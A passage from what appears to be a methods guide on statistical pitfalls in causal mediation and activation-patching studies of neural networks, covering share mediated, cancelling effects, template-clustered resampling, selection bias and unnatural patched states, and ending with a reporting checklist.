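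*Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) describes the first kind of average as the mean of individual treatment effects and the second as a summary of average event probabilities. For a network, the mean of the log odds ratios measures how far the edit shifts the network's preference on an average prompt, which is usually what a study of mechanisms needs. The pooled version measures how much the edit changes the overall odds of the answer across these prompts. It suits a study of behaviour if the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, but even then the change in average probability is easier to understand than the pooled log odds ratio.

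### The share mediated

Researchers often summarise the split between direct and indirect effects by dividing TIE by TE. The result can be read as a percentage of the total effect only when the two effects have the same sign.

*Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (Sium, Shafee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a programme to discourage steroid use among high school football players. The programme lowered intentions to use steroids by 0.139 overall. It also gave the players more reasons for using them, which raised intentions by 0.042, while the direct effect was −0.181. The share mediated is therefore 0.042/−0.139, or −30%. If the indirect effect had been larger in magnitude than the direct effect, the share would have exceeded 100%.

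The share is also unstable when the total effect is small. Sium and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets with a yes/no outcome, a direct effect of 0.40 in log odds and an indirect effect of −0.38. The true share is −19, but the estimates ranged from about −107,000 to 12,000. They propose two measures that always lie between 0 and 1:

magnitude share = |indirect effect| / (|direct effect| + |indirect effect|)

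degree of suppression = 1 − |TE| / (|direct effect| + |indirect effect|)

For the steroid programme these are 0.19 and 0.38, the second meaning that 38% of the combined size of the two effects cancels out. These measures avoid the extreme values, but they still depend on the scale and on whether the indirect effect is the TIE or the PIE, and the magnitude share does not show the direction of the effect. The signed PDE and TIE give more information in the same number of figures.

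*Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* (Carter, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the share mediated only when the total, direct and indirect effects all act in the same direction. It also advises considering whether to continue with a mediation analysis when there is no evidence of a total effect. The second recommendation is less compelling for networks, where the four runs can show that the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly.

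*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) constructs such a cancellation in a toy model of an AI agent. One step retrieves a value of 0 or 1. Half of the outcome depends directly on this value, and half depends on a later step that copies the value nine times out of ten and otherwise reverses it. On the runs where the later step reverses the value, changing the retrieved value moves the two halves in opposite directions, so the total effect is exactly zero even though the retrieval step has a direct effect.

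Mahale had planned to rank an agent's steps by the share mediated, but found that this could put a step whose direct and indirect effects oppose each other above one whose whole effect is mediated. The problem is smaller when comparing heads or neurons on the same edit, because TE is the same for all of them and dividing by it does not change their order if TE is positive. The problem still arises when comparing different edits, tasks or models.

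A study that reports a share should average the effects before dividing. Suppose one prompt has a TIE of 0.5 and a TE of 0.1, and another has a TIE of 1.5 and a TE of 3.9. The mean of the two shares is 269%, while the mean TIE divided by the mean TE is 50%.

### Effects that cancel across inputs

A mediator with a TIE of 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half has a mean TIE of zero, the same as a mediator with no effect. Total effects can cancel in the same way. For the smallest model that Ban and colleagues tested, the mean total effect was 0.04 but the standard deviation was 1.09, so changing the predicate often shifted the log odds considerably in both directions.

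Averaging can hide an interaction when a data set contains every pair in both directions. To combine the two directions, a researcher has to reverse the outcome for half of the pairs, so that "nurse" to "man" counts towards "he" and "man" to "nurse" counts towards "she". In the running example, the TIE is 1.57 in one direction and 0.78 in the other. The corresponding values of INT are 0.79 and −0.79, so its mean is zero however strong the interaction is. Reporting the two directions separately avoids this. More generally, it helps to report the standard deviation of each effect and the fraction of inputs on which it is positive.

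### How certain is the mean?

Each effect is exact for its own pair of inputs, so the uncertainty is about other inputs of the same kind. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that resetting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 3.68 ± 0.15, a 95% interval for the mean over 1,000 prompt pairs. If they treated the pairs as independent, the standard deviation across pairs is about 2.4, so the effect on any one pair could be very different from the mean, even though the mean is estimated precisely.

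Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar variation when they computed exact indirect effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. They describe this as instability, but some of it is probably due to real differences between prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts, a standard deviation of that size would give a standard error of 1.6% of the mean.

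The variation matters more when researchers use the scores to select a circuit. Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs 100 times and repeated the whole circuit search each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. The searches used fast approximations that were noisier than exact patching, so this figure would not apply directly to a study that uses the four runs.

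Treating inputs as independent can make a result look too certain. Vig and colleagues' 17 templates and 169 professions can produce 2,873 prompts, but there are still only 17 sentence frames. If every template contributes m prompts and the effects within a template have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than a plain t-test assumes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Ban and colleagues used a plain t-test on 164 pairs, some of which may share a predicate. Suppose each predicate appeared in about eight pairs, and results from pairs with the same predicate had a correlation of 0.5 (both figures are invented). The variance of the mean would then be 4.5 times as large, and the standard error 2.1 times as large. Their highest t statistic would fall from 13.7 to 6.5, which is still strong evidence, but another model's would fall from 4.5 to 2.1, which is much less convincing.

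The usual remedy is to resample by template:

1. Draw whole templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep all the prompts that belong to each template drawn, and recalculate every effect.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling the inputs needs no new runs of the network, because the researcher already has the four log odds for each input. It also gives intervals for INT and the share mediated. If prompts share both templates and professions, the researcher should resample both. With only a few templates, the interval will be unreliable, and writing more templates will help more than adding professions. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling as a routine check, but they resampled inputs individually, which does not account for shared templates.

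### Choosing neurons and measuring them

Selecting the neurons with the largest effects and then measuring them on the same inputs exaggerates their importance. Suppose 1,000 neurons all have a true mean TIE of zero, and the limited set of prompts adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each. The top ten will have an average measured TIE of about 0.13, but their average on new prompts would be close to zero.

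Ban and colleagues chose the top 1% of neurons in each layer and then measured their joint effect, without describing a separate set of inputs for that measurement, so some of the joint effect may come from the selection. Choosing the neurons on one set of inputs and measuring their effect on another would avoid this problem. Prompts that share a template or predicate should all go in the same set, since otherwise the second set is not really new.

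*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also proposes applying the whole method, including any selection, to networks with randomised weights. If these networks often produce results as strong as the trained network's, the method has not found anything that training put there. In Vig and colleagues' filtered data, for example, GPT-2 small had a positive average effect even with random weights. But a random network is a weak baseline, so getting stronger results from the trained network does not show that an explanation is correct.

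### Patched states that never occur naturally

L10 is exact for the patched network, but the patch may put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. We may therefore learn little from it about how the network normally operates, and using more prompts cannot solve this problem.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily combining values from natural activations can produce an activation that does not occur naturally. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

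They also build a small network in which an unnatural state gives a misleading result. Inputs of class A activate one of two hidden units, and inputs of class B activate neither. A third unit is inactive for both classes. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changes the output to A, as expected. In one of the two cases, however, the change comes entirely from the third unit, so the patch produces the right answer through a path the network never uses on natural inputs.

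In real models, Grant and colleagues found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that the methods can still be valid, because some departures don't affect the computation being studied. A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the output in another. They therefore recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and testing patches in several contexts, but they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. None of the three methods simply swaps a head's or neuron's value, as the four runs do, so it remains unclear how often such swaps give misleading results.

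One response is to flag suspicious patches automatically, as *reward-lens* does by comparing a patched activation with that component's values on ordinary inputs. It uses a distance that accounts for how the values vary together, and flags distances above 2 by default. This check has two problems for the four runs. First, if activations are normally distributed in 64 dimensions, the size of a head's output in GPT-2 small before projection into the residual stream, an ordinary activation has a distance of about 8, so nearly all would be flagged. Second, the patched value in a plain swap comes from an ordinary run, so it is natural on its own, though its combination with the rest of the network may not be. A better check would compare the residual stream after the patch with the stream on ordinary inputs, and set the threshold using the distances found on those inputs.

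Mahale suggests reporting the probability that the system would have produced the imposed state on its own. In the toy agent, this probability is about 90% when the intervention leaves the retrieved value unchanged and 10% when the intervention changes it. The average is 50% no matter how reliably the later step copies the value, so it is uninformative. Likewise, a measure of naturalness for patching should include only the runs in which the patch changes something.

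### What to report

Publishing the four log odds for every input, along with the probabilities of the two answers, would let readers recalculate the effects with either pairing, on another scale or with another method of averaging. The paper itself should state:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Input pairs | How many there are, how the researchers made or chose them, and which share templates or words |
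| Outcome | The two answers or groups of answers, and their probabilities in all four runs |
| Scale | Log odds, odds or probability, with the logarithm's base if it is not e |
| Baseline | Which input is 0 and which is 1, and whether the data include both directions |
| Mediator | The components and token positions patched, and whether the researchers selected them on separate inputs |
| Four log odds | The averages of L00, L10, L01 and L11 |
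| Effects | TE, PDE, TIE and PIE by name, not only "direct" and "indirect" |
| Interaction | INT, with its sign |
| Averaging | The mean of the separate log odds ratios, or the log odds ratio of the average probabilities |
| Variation and uncertainty | The standard deviation across inputs, and an interval that allows for shared templates |
| Patched states | How far the network's state after patching departs from its states on ordinary inputs |
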